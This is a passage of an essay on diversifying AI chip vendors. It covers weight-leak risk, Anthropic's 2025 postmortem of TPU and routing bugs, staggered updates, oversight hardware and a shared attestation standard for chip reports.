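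Checking a finished answer is often three to five times faster than writing it, so rechecking 1 per cent of answers on a second platform would add only about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent to the service's computing. However, the second platform needs a copy of the weights. If each platform had a 2 per cent chance of leaking them, adding the check would raise the total risk of a leak to almost 4 per cent. The check also would not reveal that an attacker had already altered the weights, because both platforms would run the same altered model.

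### What three platforms cost Anthropic

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, is a rare account of running the same models on Trainium, Nvidia chips and TPUs. It explains why some users had received poor answers from Claude models for several weeks. The three causes were accidental, and two affected only TPUs.

On 5 August the company began sending some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, because of a routing mistake rather than a hardware fault. The mistake affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and, after a routine change on 29 August, 16 per cent in the worst hour.

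On 25 August Anthropic engineers installed a faulty configuration on TPU servers. Some users who asked questions in English then received answers containing stray Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

A separate update exposed a flaw in the compiler for TPUs. When a model chose its next word, the software sometimes discarded the most likely one. Engineers had removed a workaround that had hidden the flaw since December 2024, because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the error occurred depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on.

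Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic writes that it must carefully test every infrastructure change on all platforms and configurations. A company that runs each of five models on three platforms has 15 combinations to test, compared with five on a single platform. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside commentators also emphasised this difficulty.

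The episode supports Schneier's objection that diversity requires more expertise, but diversity also helped, because Anthropic's Nvidia and Trainium servers did not have the two TPU faults. If the company had used only TPUs, those faults could have reached more of its users. The account does not include the cost of the extra platforms or the number of faults Anthropic would have had with only one platform.

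Comparing answers between platforms might have exposed the TPU faults sooner. Karvonen and colleagues cite the compiler flaw as a reason for developing their method, which also detected faults they had deliberately introduced. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and decided to run quality checks continuously on the systems its customers use.

### Four ways to reduce dependence

The options below protect against different harms, and developers and governments can combine them.

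| Option | Outages | Theft of weights | Reliability of chip reports | Ease of introducing chip rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several vendors for each developer | Each developer can keep part of its service | More places to steal the same weights | A cheater can use whichever vendor's chips are broken | Harder, because every vendor must take part |
| Different vendors for different developers | Some developers keep running | One platform per model, but more chance that some model leaks | A broken vendor affects only its own customers | Harder, for the same reason |
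| Staggered updates | Fewer developers install a faulty release | Late patches can make theft easier | A bad release spreads more slowly | Almost unchanged |
| One chip vendor and independent oversight hardware | No protection | No protection | Evidence survives a failure of the chips | Easy for the chips, but the other devices need their own rules |

Using several vendors is most valuable to a developer whose customers cannot tolerate an interruption, provided that it keeps spare capacity on each platform.

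If developers each choose a different vendor, the field becomes more varied without every company paying for three platforms, but nobody assigns vendors to developers. *Software diversity* (Neti, Somayaji and Locasto, 2012) treats this kind of choice as an anti-coordination game, in which each player does better by choosing differently from the others. The paper notes that buyers also care about things other than security. A developer that leaves Nvidia pays to rewrite its software, while part of the benefit goes to the public and to other developers. Governments could correct this by buying AI services from developers that use different chips.

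Staggered updates are the cheapest option. If ten developers installed each release in pairs, one pair per week, a fault that appeared within a week would disable two developers instead of ten. But the last pair would receive every security fix four weeks late. Attackers may need only days to work out an attack from a fix, so urgent fixes require much shorter gaps. Even gaps of a few hours would have spared most of CrowdStrike's customers, because the company quickly withdrew its faulty file.

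Independent oversight hardware, such as power sensors and network recorders, preserves some evidence if somebody breaks the chips' root of trust. It does not help keep a service running or model weights secret.

A second chip vendor could make oversight less reliable. Suppose each vendor's root of trust has a 5 per cent chance of having been broken, independently of the other's. A cheater with chips from one vendor then has a 5 per cent chance of being able to falsify the chips' reports. With chips from two vendors, that chance rises to about 9.8 per cent, because the cheater can run the hidden work on whichever vendor's chips are broken. Two vendors help the overseer only if each one's chips check the other's work.

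### Keeping rules simple with more than one vendor

Using several vendors also makes chip-based rules easier to avoid. A government would have to apply a rule to all the main vendors at about the same time, or developers could move sensitive jobs to chips the rule didn't cover.

A shared open standard, like the Caliptra design that several chipmakers developed together, could keep part of the benefit of having one vendor. It would define what a chip must report, how it signs the report and how an overseer checks it.

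Sharing the format of the reports would be safer than sharing the code that produces them, because one mistake in shared code could falsify reports from every brand. If each vendor also kept its own keys, an attacker who stole Nvidia's key could not forge a report from an AMD chip.

Separate code would not prevent every shared failure. Knight and Leveson's students started from a carefully checked specification, and many still made the same mistakes. The standard itself could also be wrong. Its designers could publish test cases for the hardest parts and pay outsiders to attack each vendor's version.

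A standard would also take longer to introduce than a change made by a single powerful company, because several vendors would have to negotiate and any of them could delay. But governments could allow exports only of chips that meet the standard, which would give every vendor that sells abroad a reason to adopt it.
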